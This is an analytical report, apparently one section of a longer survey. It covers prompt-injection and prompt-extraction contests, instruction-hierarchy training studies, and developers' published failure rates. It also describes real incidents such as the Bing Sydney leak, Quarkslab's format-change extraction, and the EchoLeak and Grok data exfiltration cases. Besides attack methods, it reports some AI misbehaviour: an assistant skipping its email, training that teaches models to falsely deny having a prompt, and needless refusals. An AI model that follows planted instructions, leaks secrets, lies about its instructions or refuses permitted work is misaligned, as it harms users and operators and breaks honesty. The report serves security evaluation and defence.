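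The title of Gray Swan's own summary, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), overstates what the contest showed. A language model judged the answers, and no real users tried to spot the attacks. The organisers also chose the pass mark from experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on this one. Some users might notice a missing email or an odd explanation that the judge accepted, while others would overlook a plain warning.

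### Why 0.5 to 8.5 per cent is not a fall from 29.8 per cent

The 29.8 per cent figure is a rate per session for breaches of confidentiality, while the later contest's figures are rates per attempt for many kinds of harmful action, usually with the concealment requirement. The headline figures therefore do not establish that indirect injection became much harder between the two contests. The table shows how much the denominator alone can change a result.

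| Contest | What counted as success | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaTML, 2024 | Correct secret | Chats | 4.0% |
| Gray Swan, 2025, both routes | Policy violation | Sessions | 12.7% |
| Gray Swan, 2025, both routes | Policy violation | Attempts | 3.4% |
| Gray Swan, indirect only | Harmful action, usually concealed | Attempts | 3.2% |
| Gray Swan, indirect only | Harmful action, usually concealed | Attacks submitted for judging | 12.8% |

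Players in the later contest could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack, and they submitted only 67,634 of their attempts. Dividing successes by submissions instead of attempts gives a rate four times as high. Per attempt, the two Gray Swan contests have almost the same overall success rate. However, the 2025 figure includes direct attacks and has no concealment requirement, and the contests used different models and scenarios, so the similar rates don't show that security stayed the same.

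The rates that Dziemian and colleagues report are probably higher than a typical attacker would achieve. Players could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, the organisers had asked vendors to switch off separate safety filters, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues call the rates an upper bound on vulnerability to a single-turn attack because of what players could see and knew, but a more skilled attacker could do better than the average player. The 50 most active players made about 88 per cent of the attempts, so the rates depend heavily on a few people's methods.

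Running the same attacks on several models is a better way to compare them. After the contest, the organisers selected 2,679 successful attacks and reran them. The attacks worked 45 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent of the time on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Players had originally used 344 of these attacks to break Gemini 2.5 Pro, which makes the older model look worse. But even if all 344 worked on it again, the rest would have succeeded about 37 per cent of the time, so the newer model was clearly more resistant to this set. However, nobody had revised the attacks to suit Gemini 3 Pro, and players might have found others that worked on it.

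Attacks that worked on resistant models also tended to work on weaker ones. Those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, while none of the attacks selected from successes against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A company that tests its agent only with attacks that beat weak models could therefore overestimate how secure the agent is.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped analyse the contest, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that evaluations need to keep changing because attackers do. The organisers said they would try to provide quarterly updates with new scenarios and the latest models. Gray Swan's *Latest News*, whose posts run to August 2026, includes no results from a later round.

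Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reports newer results from an "IPI benchmark" that may be related, without saying who built it. A single attempt succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, the success rates rose to 2.0 and 20.0 per cent. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, those rates would be about 3 and 38 per cent. The lower reported rates suggest that some cases were much easier than others, as in the SaTML contest.

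### Six thousand emails without a leak

In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval, a software developer, published the email address of an AI assistant and invited strangers to steal a secret from it. The assistant, called Fiu, ran on Claude Opus 4.6 through a program called OpenClaw and could read a file of credentials. About 15 lines in its prompt prohibited it from revealing, quoting or paraphrasing the file, and from disclosing credentials or sending data out because of something in an email. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reported 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders within three days and no leak. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) reported that the total had reached 6,000 attempts by June, still without a leak.

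The challenge is closer to the shop's situation than the Gray Swan contests are, because an explicit confidentiality instruction protected a specific secret. Fiu could also send email, and according to the challenge's website (hackmyclaw, 2026), only a prompt instruction barred it from doing so without its owner's approval. A successful attacker therefore had to get Fiu to ignore two rules, one about the secret and one about replying.

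If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, setting the chance of $n$ failures in a row, $(1-p)^n$, equal to 5 per cent gives the largest $p$ that is still reasonably consistent with the failures:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 6,000 failures, this limit is 0.05 per cent, or one success in 2,000 attempts, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about that. At a rate of 0.05 per cent, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 39 per cent chance of getting the secret.

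The real attempts were not independent, and Fiu did not properly consider all of them. After a few hundred attacks, it began skipping emails it classed as likely injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. An assistant may be more suspicious when its inbox is full of attacks than when one planted instruction appears among a day's orders and invoices. Many of the emails were also variations on one idea, including 20 that one person sent in four minutes. If only 1,000 of the 6,000 were separate tests, the limit rises to 0.3 per cent.

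A more serious problem is that the calculation applies only to attacks like those people sent. Suppose one person in 10,000 knows a message that would always work. The chance that none of 2,000 randomly chosen senders knows it is $0.9999^{2000}$, or about 82 per cent. The long run of failures would then be likely, even though a few people could extract the secret every time. The prize, which eventually reached $1,000, may have been too small to attract them. Willison also warns that 6,000 failures don't guarantee safety against a more sophisticated attacker, although he thinks developers' training has made these attacks much harder.

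The result is still too strong to put down to luck. At players' 0.5 per cent success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan contest, 6,000 attempts would have produced about 30 leaks. Even 1,000 effective attempts would have produced five on average, with less than a 1 per cent chance of none. Several differences could explain why success was rarer in Irarrázaval's challenge. The model was newer, and the prompt named both the protected file and the channel of attack. Requests for credentials are also more conspicuous than the actions in the Gray Swan scenarios, which the organisers had designed to resemble the agent's normal work.

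The contests also differed in the feedback they gave. Failed attempts received no reply under the challenge's rules, so senders learned little from them. Gray Swan's players could read the agent's response each time and revise their text.

Irarrázaval concluded that "simple instructions work" and that his short prompt "was enough". But he never ran the same challenge without the instructions, so his experiment can't show how much of the result was due to them and how much to the model. He also wrote that the choice of model was probably why nobody succeeded, and that smaller models might have failed. Email attacks can succeed against Opus 4.6. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Email (n=50)* (2026), an entry on a site that collects benchmark results, lists a 2 per cent success rate for it over 50 cases, or one success. The same list gives 20 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex.

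Irarrázaval wrote that he would have Fiu answer every email if he had unlimited credits. The attacks he saw were mostly one-off messages, and he thinks a patient attacker with 20 exchanges would be more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once. In the SaTML data, conversations with several messages succeeded more often than single messages, which is consistent with his view. A version of his challenge with replies would give the supplier nearly the same feedback that a customer gets in the chat window.

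## What developers train for and report

Irarrázaval thought the choice of model was probably why nobody stole his assistant's secret. An operator writes the confidentiality instruction, but the developer's training largely determines how much weight the model gives it.

### Declining without lying

OpenAI ranks the sources of instructions in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the order, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user and tool. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only when it does not conflict with a higher-ranked one. The clothes shop's confidentiality instruction would normally go in the developer message, so it outranks a customer's request for the discount code. The supplier's email reaches the model as a tool result and ranks below both. A model that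 followed this order imperfectly should therefore still resist the supplier's email better than the customer's request.

The order does not specify what the model should say when it refuses. A customer might ask whether the assistant has private instructions, or whether a staff code exists. The assistant could truthfully reply that it has information it cannot share, which protects the code but confirms there is something to extract. A flat denial would hide more, but it would be false. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows a model to decline to share a system prompt but not to lie about it.

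Honesty also limits how a model can respond to guesses. If the customer tries one code after another, and the assistant truthfully rejects each wrong guess but declines to comment on the right one, the refusal reveals the code. To protect the code, the assistant has to decline to comment on every guess, including the wrong ones. Players in the SaTML contest used a similar weakness when they checked guesses against a defence's behaviour.

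Sometimes the operator wants the model to reveal part of what it knows. In OpenAI's example, the operator tells a model acting as a maths tutor to help without giving away the answer. When a student pleads for the answer, the desired response factors the equation and asks the student to finish it. Two digits of a discount code would also be a hint, but the shop would regard them as a leak. The operator's instructions outrank the user's in both cases, so the operator's wording has to make clear whether the model may give hints.

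### How OpenAI first trained the ranking

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that prompt injection works largely because models give an operator's text the same priority as text from strangers. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example. In the first, the lower-ranked instruction was compatible with the higher-ranked one. The researchers split a request, such as writing a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces at different priority levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. In the second, the instructions conflicted, and they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

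For prompt extraction, the researchers had a language model write requests to reveal the system prompt. They produced the target answers by telling a model to refuse as if it could not see that prompt. They also included harmless questions that the model was supposed to answer, such as whether the assistant had a browser. They left out attempts to extract passwords to test whether the training carried over to those attacks.

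The researchers built the indirect injection examples from existing web-browsing tasks. An attacker model, rewarded for confusing the original model, inserted instructions into the search results. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the answer it would have given without those instructions. They treated every instruction in a search result as one the model should ignore.

A model that acts as if its prompt were invisible may have to say something false. In one training example, a user asks what the first message of the chat says, and the target answer is that the user's message is the first. Examples like this teach a model to deny having a prompt as well as to withhold it. Some of the newer models described earlier also denied having a secret, though nobody has traced those denials to this kind of training.

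Wallace and colleagues reported a 63 per cent improvement in defence against system prompt extraction. They counted a leak when the output contained more than half of the individual words in a system prompt, so a reply containing only the discount code would not have counted. Their two password tests are more relevant to a short secret, and results improved on those too, although the training had included no such attacks. The largest gain on any test of untrained attack types was 34 per cent.

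The researchers also compared the training with an instruction alone. They gave a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without the new training a system message that explained the ranking and told the model not to disclose its instructions, passwords or access keys. The trained model did far better, and adding the message to it sometimes helped further. This is good evidence that training can matter more than a carefully worded prompt, at least for a model of that generation.

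The training also made the model refuse some harmless requests. It did noticeably worse than the untrained version on two of the tests for such refusals, one of which consisted of ordinary questions about the system prompt. A customer who only wants to know what the shop's assistant can do could be refused an answer.

### Attacks generated during training

The 2024 examples were fixed before training began. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) instead generated attacks while they trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's responses and makes high-scoring ones more likely. (*Where You Inject Matters* is a separate study whose first author is also named Guo.)

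They defined correct behaviour with sets of acceptable replies. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible replies and $C_i$ the set that satisfies the instructions from role $i$, starting with the highest-ranked role. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some reply satisfies both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the shop example, the operator's rule first excludes every reply that contains the code. If the customer asks for an answer in Spanish, the acceptable replies are those in Spanish that don't contain the code. If she asks for the code, no acceptable reply can satisfy her, so the same replies remain acceptable as before she asked.

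The formula does not properly handle a request buried in a longer message. The customer's letter asks for both a summary and the code, so no reply can satisfy her whole message and the operator's rule. Taken literally, the formula would discard the whole message, including the harmless request for a summary. According to the paper's text, a model should ignore only the conflicting instructions, which is more sensible but requires the model to find and separate them first.

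Under the formula, the model should comply if planted text in the supplier's email asks it to forward a stock list and neither the operator nor the employee has prohibited this. The 2024 training would have taught the model to ignore the same request. A ranking can therefore protect a secret that a rule mentions, but protecting anything else also requires the principle that text in a tool result is data rather than instructions.

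The training worked as follows:

1. A language model wrote a task consisting of a high-ranked instruction, such as keeping a PIN private, a blank space for a lower-ranked message, and a short program to check the reply. The researchers tested each program on replies that should pass and replies that should fail, then reviewed the tasks by hand.
2. During training, an attacker model without safety guardrails wrote a message for the blank space. It tried the message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, saw the result and revised it, up to a fixed number of tries.
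3. GPT-5-Mini answered the final attack several times, and the program scored each answer.
4. The training procedure made the passing answers more likely. The attacker then faced a stronger model, so its later attacks had to be harder.

The researchers kept the tasks simple so that failures would reflect wrong priorities rather than task difficulty. They used programs as graders because a model in training can learn to fool a language model judge. Judging by their names, at least five of the 19 basic task types concern secrets or the system prompt. Others require valid formatting or ban emoji or swearing.

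A grading program that only searches responses for the PIN gives full marks to both an honest refusal and a false claim that no PIN exists. Training with this program can teach a model to keep a secret, but it doesn't reward the model for being honest about having one.

### Results for secrets and for planted text

Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent, but the individual results show that little of this gain came from keeping secrets better.

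| Test | What the model had to do | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, rule in system message | Keep a password | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf, rule in developer message | Keep a password | 98% | 100% |
| Maths tutor, rule in system message | Withhold an answer | 96% | 99% |
| Maths tutor, rule in developer message | Withhold an answer | 97% | 99% |
| Tensor Trust, rule in system message | Resist attacks from the bank game | 86% | 94% |
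| Tensor Trust, rule in developer message | Resist attacks from the bank game | 76% | 91% |
| OpenAI's internal injection test | Ignore instructions in tool results | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2 | Resist direct and planted attacks | 88% | 91% |

Only the first four rows are clearly about secrecy, and GPT-5-Mini scored at least 96 per cent on them before the new training. The Gandalf attacks come from a public game released in 2023, so a near-perfect score mainly shows that a newer model resists old attacks. Tensor Trust included hijacking as well as extraction, so its rows are harder to interpret.

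The gain against instructions in tool results was much larger, from 44 to 100 per cent. This suggests that training a model on simple rules can help it in quite different situations, such as when a tool result contains an instruction to send a malicious email. But the internal test uses a fixed set of attacks.

People who could revise their attacks still succeeded fairly often. Guo and colleagues paid 127 remote workers to attack the IH-Challenge tasks, with a bonus for success. The workers succeeded on 36.2 per cent of their tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7 per cent against the trained version. Per attempt, the rates were 1.5 and 0.4 per cent. The workers averaged 33 attempts per task against the original model and 52 against the trained one. These rates combine all the task types, so a successful attack may have produced a banned emoji rather than a secret.

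The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the finished model, which could no longer adapt. The attacker's success rate started low and gradually rose.

### The cost in needless refusals

A model that refuses whenever it sees the word "password" would do well on most secrecy tests but be irritating to use. To discourage such refusals, the developers included a password in some of the training tasks, stated that it was not confidential, and counted refusing to reveal it as a failure.

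GPT-5-Mini's score on tasks of this type rose from 79 to 100 per cent. The training had included very similar tasks, so a modified version of Tensor Trust is a better test of needless refusals. The score on that test barely changed, falling from 91 to 90 per cent. Two broader measures fell a little more, with the model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model dropping from 71 to 66 per cent and a score for user preferences dropping from 0.46 to 0.40.

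Leaving the non-confidential passwords out of training shows what they achieved:

| Training tasks | Average robustness | Score for avoiding needless refusals | Helpfulness on safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 95.0% | 77.3% |
| Without the tasks that penalise refusal | 95.7% | 83.1% | 61.3% |

The second version was slightly more robust but much less useful. If a developer published only robustness figures, that version would look like the better model. In the shop, it might refuse to tell a member of staff about a code she is entitled to use.

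### Direct and indirect attacks in OpenAI's system cards

Developers publish safety results for new models in documents called system cards. OpenAI's recent cards report direct and indirect attacks separately, using an automated attacker called GPT-Red. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained it by self-play (*GPT-Red*, 2026). It earned rewards for successful attacks, while a group of defending models trained at the same time and earned rewards for resisting the attacks and finishing their original tasks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

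OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the attacker GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of the scenarios in a copy of Gray Swan's indirect injection contest, while people did so in 13 per cent. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the leading model in its family, failed on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct attacks.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the same direct rate for Sol and an indirect rate of 3.77 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms the indirect rate. It reports that robustness rose from 96.23 per cent to 99.79 per cent with the new model, and the first figure means that 3.77 per cent of attacks succeeded. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reports results for GPT-6 Sol that OpenAI published in October. The table converts robustness scores into failure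 rates.

| Model | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November, so these figures describe earlier versions of both GPT-6 models.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect attacks succeeded about 75 times as often as direct ones. The ranking of sources would suggest the opposite, since tool results rank lowest, but the two sets of attacks differ in almost everything except the attacker, GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the direct set as an updated version of its instruction hierarchy tasks, with improved grading. In these tasks, a system or developer message states a rule, and GPT-Red writes one lower-ranked message to get the model to break it. The indirect set resembles the scenarios from Gray Swan's contest. GPT-Red controls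 one piece of outside content and tries to make an agent do something the user did not request.

The model has an explicit rule to follow in the direct set, while in the indirect set it often has to infer that the user would not want the action. The direct tasks were also closer to the model's training, since GPT-5.6 had practised against GPT-Red on similar tasks, whereas the contest scenarios and their goals were new to GPT-Red. Either difference could explain much of the gap. A planted request for a code that the operator has explicitly protected would combine features of both sets, and neither rate predicts how often it would work.

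### What counts as a failure

The direct rate counts any breach of the stated rules as a success for the attacker, even if no secret leaks. The direct tasks that Wallace and colleagues describe include keeping a PIN private, making text replacements and converting text into a fixed format. In one published example, the system prompt contains a PIN, a password and a ban on emoji and other symbols. The attacker asks for a reply in Chinese, which the grading program treats as a breach of the symbol ban, although both secrets stay private. The improved grading in the GPT-5.6 card may have removed cases like this.

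An average over many rules can also hide a weakness in one of them. If a tenth of the direct attacks sought a secret and all the failures were among those attacks, the failure rate for secrets would be 0.5 per cent rather than 0.05 per cent. The combined figure doesn't show how the failures were distributed, so the rate for secrets could also be lower than the average.

An overall rate can also hide differences between types of attack. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 per cent of a particularly strong type of direct attack, in which the attacker's text imitates the model's own reasoning. This is a very large improvement on GPT-5.1, which resisted only 5.2 per cent. But the remaining failure rate of 4.1 per cent is about 80 times Sol's overall failure rate for direct attacks in OpenAI's test set. An attacker who knows which type works best will favour it, so the overall rate understates that attacker's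 chance of success.

The indirect rate is an even weaker measure of whether a model follows confidentiality instructions, because it covers many kinds of harmful action. In some of Wallace and colleagues' published examples, GPT-Red tries to obtain an access key or internal company files. Others involve a fraudulent payment instruction or a malicious software package.

Both are also rates per attempt, because OpenAI divides the number of successful attacks by the total number of queries to the defending model.

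### One model, five failure rates

OpenAI's two cards contain five results for GPT-5.6 Sol on tests in which an agent encounters untrusted instructions. The results range from 0 to 52 per cent.

| Test | Attacks | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Connectors | Known attacks in results from connected apps | 0.0% |
| GPT-Red | Attacks that GPT-Red revises, counted per query | 3.77% |
| Search and function calling | Stronger versions of the known attacks | 9.0% |
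| Gray Swan benchmark | 1,810 selected attacks, up to 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| Simulated message board | Improper instructions posted for the agent to find | 52% |

The message board result comes from a study of how agents respond to other agents, which OpenAI does not classify as prompt injection. An agent working on a browsing task could find posts urging it to disclose private information or approve illicit access, among other things. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52 per cent figure does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra never followed the posts' instructions.

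The size of an improvement depends on the test. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the failure rate against GPT-Red's indirect attacks fell by a factor of 18. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance per attempt would have fallen from about 2.1 to 0.6 per cent, a factor of 3.5. OpenAI trained Astra with the GPT-Red method, so the model may be especially good at resisting that attacker. The two tests also use different attacks and tasks, but Gray Swan's outside test is probably the better guide to how well a model will resist an unfamiliar attacker.

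The results for smaller models are also hard to interpret. TechRepublic gives indirect failure rates of 3.32 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94 per cent for Luna, the cheapest of the three, both lower than Sol's. But Luna did worst in the search and function-calling test, failing 10.3 per cent of the time. A less capable model may not recognise some attacks but still fail to carry them out, as Evertz and colleagues suspected of the smallest models in their study. A lower attack success rate therefore need not mean that a model is better at recognising attacks.

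### Why the developers' figures do not form a ranking

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the system card, lists a 0.41 per cent success rate for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks, compared with 2.09 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario.

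The meaning of Fable 5's 0.41 per cent depends on its denominator, so comparing it with GPT-6 Astra's 0.21 per cent does not establish that Astra is twice as secure. If 0.41 per cent is the share of scenarios that the attacker broke within 200 attempts, Fable 5 resisted the attacker in almost every scenario. If it is the success rate of a single attempt, and attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker with 200 attempts would break 56 per cent of scenarios.

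The companies also used different attackers and tasks. Using the same attacker would solve only part of the problem. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red adapts its attacks to the model it targets, and that attacks that work on one model often fail on another. Replaying attacks developed against OpenAI's models would therefore tend to favour Claude. A fairer comparison would have the same attacker develop new attacks against each model, with the same number of queries and the same tasks, and count completed thefts of the same kind of secret.

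A shared outside benchmark such as Gray Swan's comes closer to allowing comparison between models, but the benchmark version and model settings have to match. Schneier quoted a 20.0 per cent success rate within 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol on a test with a similar name, while OpenAI's card gives 27.0 per cent for the same model and number of attempts. That 7-point difference is larger than many gaps between competing models.

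Some attackers claim that the operator's rule lets them have the secret, rather than asking the model to ignore the rule. In the shop, a customer might ask for the code by claiming to be a member of staff, and a model that correctly ranks the operator above the customer could still believe her. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later Anthropic card, notes that resistance to indirect injection had improved, but lists accepting unverifiable claims of authorisation as a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1.

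GPT-Red attacked a real agent, Vendy, which ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red sent Vendy a message with invented details that made it seem to come from a trusted administrator. Vendy then cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

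## What has happened in deployed systems

OpenAI attacked its own vending machine to test whether GPT-Red could fool a working product. Most well-documented leaks from commercial assistants also came from people looking for weaknesses, usually security researchers or curious users.

### Leaks through the chat window

Microsoft began a limited release of Bing Chat in February 2023. Within days Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, got the chatbot to output its system prompt and posted the text on Twitter. The prompt included the internal name Sydney, an instruction not to disclose that name, and rules for the chatbot's answers. An extracted prompt may be the model's invention, but Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that these rules were genuine. The leak embarrassed Microsoft, but the prompt contained no passwords or customer records, and no known theft followed.

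A more recent test exposed more valuable material. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes how the security company Quarkslab attacked a customer's support assistant, with permission, on a pre-production system. The team made more than 200 attempts. In the first 129, it tried to get the assistant to disclose something about itself, and every attempt failed. Some were buried requests, which hid a question about the assistant inside a legitimate one.

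The team then stopped asking about the assistant and asked for its answers in a different output format. The second attempt produced internal data. The assistant then disclosed the names of its internal components, its tool calls, the output of its safety classifier and procedures written for support staff. It never disclosed its system prompt. Quarkslab was working for the assistant's owner, so the leak did no harm.

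The calculation used earlier for the 6,000 emails to Fiu would put the success rate of the team's first approach below about 2.3 per cent after 129 failures in a row. That limit did not apply to a different kind of request, which worked on the second try. Sahu and colleagues had found a similar weakness in controlled tests. Models that refused direct requests often complied when the request specified a configuration-file format.

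To keep the customer's details confidential, El Yadini demonstrates the attack on a mock assistant. He did not know which model the customer used, so he chose GPT-4.1-mini. That model leaked more often than any other in the test by Sahu and colleagues. He says the mock assistant shows how the attack works but not how often it succeeds.

He concludes that a guardrail in a system prompt responds to the question, not to the content of the answer. But the customer's instruction may have protected only the system prompt, in which case the assistant followed it and leaked material the instruction didn't cover.

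### Leaks through planted text

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a person's work email and documents. In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal some of that data by sending the person an email. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper named after the flaw, explains that the victim did not have to click anything. The text planted in the email got past Microsoft's injection filter, and the data left through a trusted Microsoft service.

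Microsoft rated the flaw critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The company fixed it before the details became public, and analyses published that June found no sign that anyone had used it against a real victim. The paper's subtitle calls EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. It was real-world in that it worked on a commercial product, but no theft is known.

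In 2026, Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa, put disguised instructions for Grok, xAI's assistant, on a web page, as SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports. When a user asked Grok to summarise the page, it sent the user's chats and other personal information to an address that the attacker controlled. The headline of Arntz (2026), *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more*, also mentions location data. xAI learned of the flaw in June, but Grok was still leaking data when Ars Technica reported the attack in August, whereas EchoLeak no longer worked by the time it became public.

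PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an indirect injection against Rovo, an assistant made by the software company Atlassian. A company's work tickets and internal documents ended up in the attacker's logs. Organisations can restrict Rovo's web searches, but this was not enough to stop the attack. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, reports a flaw that allowed a single crafted link to make Rovo send out company data. Atlassian has fixed that flaw.

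Fixing EchoLeak did not end attacks of this type on Copilot either. On 5 December 2026, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three similar methods, together named ReLeak.

### Whose information leaks

| Case | Route | Information exposed | Who obtained it | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, 2023 | Direct | Internal name and rules | A student | Embarrassment |
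| Quarkslab's test, 2026 | Direct | Staff procedures, tool calls, classifier output | Authorised testers | None |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Indirect | Data from a user's Copilot session | Researchers | None |
| Grok, 2026 | Indirect | A user's chats and personal information | A researcher | None reported |

The direct attacks exposed the operator's information, while the indirect attacks exposed the user's, largely because the attackers start with different access. A customer using a chatbot can already see her own data, so only the operator's is left to take. Someone who plants an instruction is outside the conversation, and to them a user's mail and files are usually worth more than the operator's rules.

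The pattern depends on what the assistant can access. If it can look up any customer's record, a direct attack can expose personal data too, as in the Gray Swan scenario with the records of 100 patients. An indirect attack can also target the operator, as when the supplier emails the clothes shop to get its discount code.

The direct-request cases are better evidence of how well confidentiality instructions work, because Bing Chat broke an explicit one. In the EchoLeak and Grok cases, the users were entitled to see their own data, so telling the assistant to keep it from them would not have helped.

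### What incident counts show

OWASP published a new edition of its list of risks for language model applications in August 2026. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's landing page for *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the research draws on thousands of real incidents. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment.

According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 (86 per cent) had enough detail for automated classifiers to sort. The final ranking gives three-quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one quarter to the incidents, because the project's leaders did not want a single year of imperfect data to override the vote.

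Prompt injection kept first place in the OWASP LLM Top 10 because of the vote. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the list on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) goes further and says that the low count means the defences are working.

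That may be true, but the count can't confirm it, because attackers may have made few serious attempts or victims may not have noticed the successful ones. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, any successful defence must come mostly from the systems around the models.

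Labeling can also lower the count of injections. Microsoft's advisory labeled EchoLeak by its cause, "AI command injection", but its effect was the disclosure of sensitive information, a separate category that is second on OWASP's list. A classifier that sorted cases by effect would record few injections, however many there were. Counting disclosures would not give the number of extraction attacks either, because that category includes accidents, such as a user entering private data that later appears in someone else's conversation.

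A vulnerability database also counts flaws rather than thefts. EchoLeak could be one entry with no known victims, and a flaw that criminals had used a thousand times could also be one entry. The OWASP figures therefore can't show how often attacks succeed, or even how many people lost data.

Excessive agency (giving an assistant more access or freedom than it needs) rose from sixth place to third. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert judgment and the incident record match most clearly. The indirect cases above fit this concern because each assistant could both read private data and send it out.

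OWASP also replaced its category "System Prompt Leakage" with a broader one, "Hidden Context Exposure", which ranks eighth. The new category includes system prompts, developer instructions, tool descriptions and policy information, according to an article that SC Media produced with OWASP. The old name was too narrow for the Quarkslab case, because an audit that checked only for leaks of the system prompt would have passed that assistant even though it was disclosing its tool calls and staff procedures.

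### Planted instructions on the public web

Incident databases contain only what somebody noticed and reported. Google's study *AI threats in the wild*, published in April 2026, looked for prompt injection attempts directly in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. The researchers searched for phrases common in known injections, had Gemini classify the intent of each match, and then reviewed the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection.

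Many of the genuine instructions were harmless too. Some were pranks that told an AI system to change its tone, and others asked it to add useful context to summaries. Businesses planted instructions to get assistants to recommend them over competitors, and some site owners tried to keep AI agents away. A few pages contained instructions meant to steal data, but these were less sophisticated than the others. Google's example appeared to be a site owner's experiment. The researchers found no significant number of advanced attacks like those security researchers published in 2025.

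Google's results support a simpler explanation for OWASP's low count, which is that few capable attackers were trying. But the archive leaves out most social media and any site that requires a login. Nobody can scan private email in this way either, so the EchoLeak email would not have appeared in the archive. A search for familiar phrases would probably also miss disguised instructions like those in the Grok attack.

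The number of malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google sees this as a sign of growing interest and expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. However, its post gives only the relative change, so the increase could be a few pages or several thousand.

Criminals may have become more serious since then. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August 2026 that criminals were developing indirect injection tools to target AI agents. A scan that ended in February could not have measured the effect of those tools.

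### How much a leaked system prompt matters

Some developers publish their system prompts, while others try to hide them. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, compared eight leading developers and listed two, Anthropic and xAI, that published system prompts for their main products. Anthropic has published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024 and keeps a log of changes. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after two incidents in which someone changed them without authorisation. The institute found no comparable openness at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

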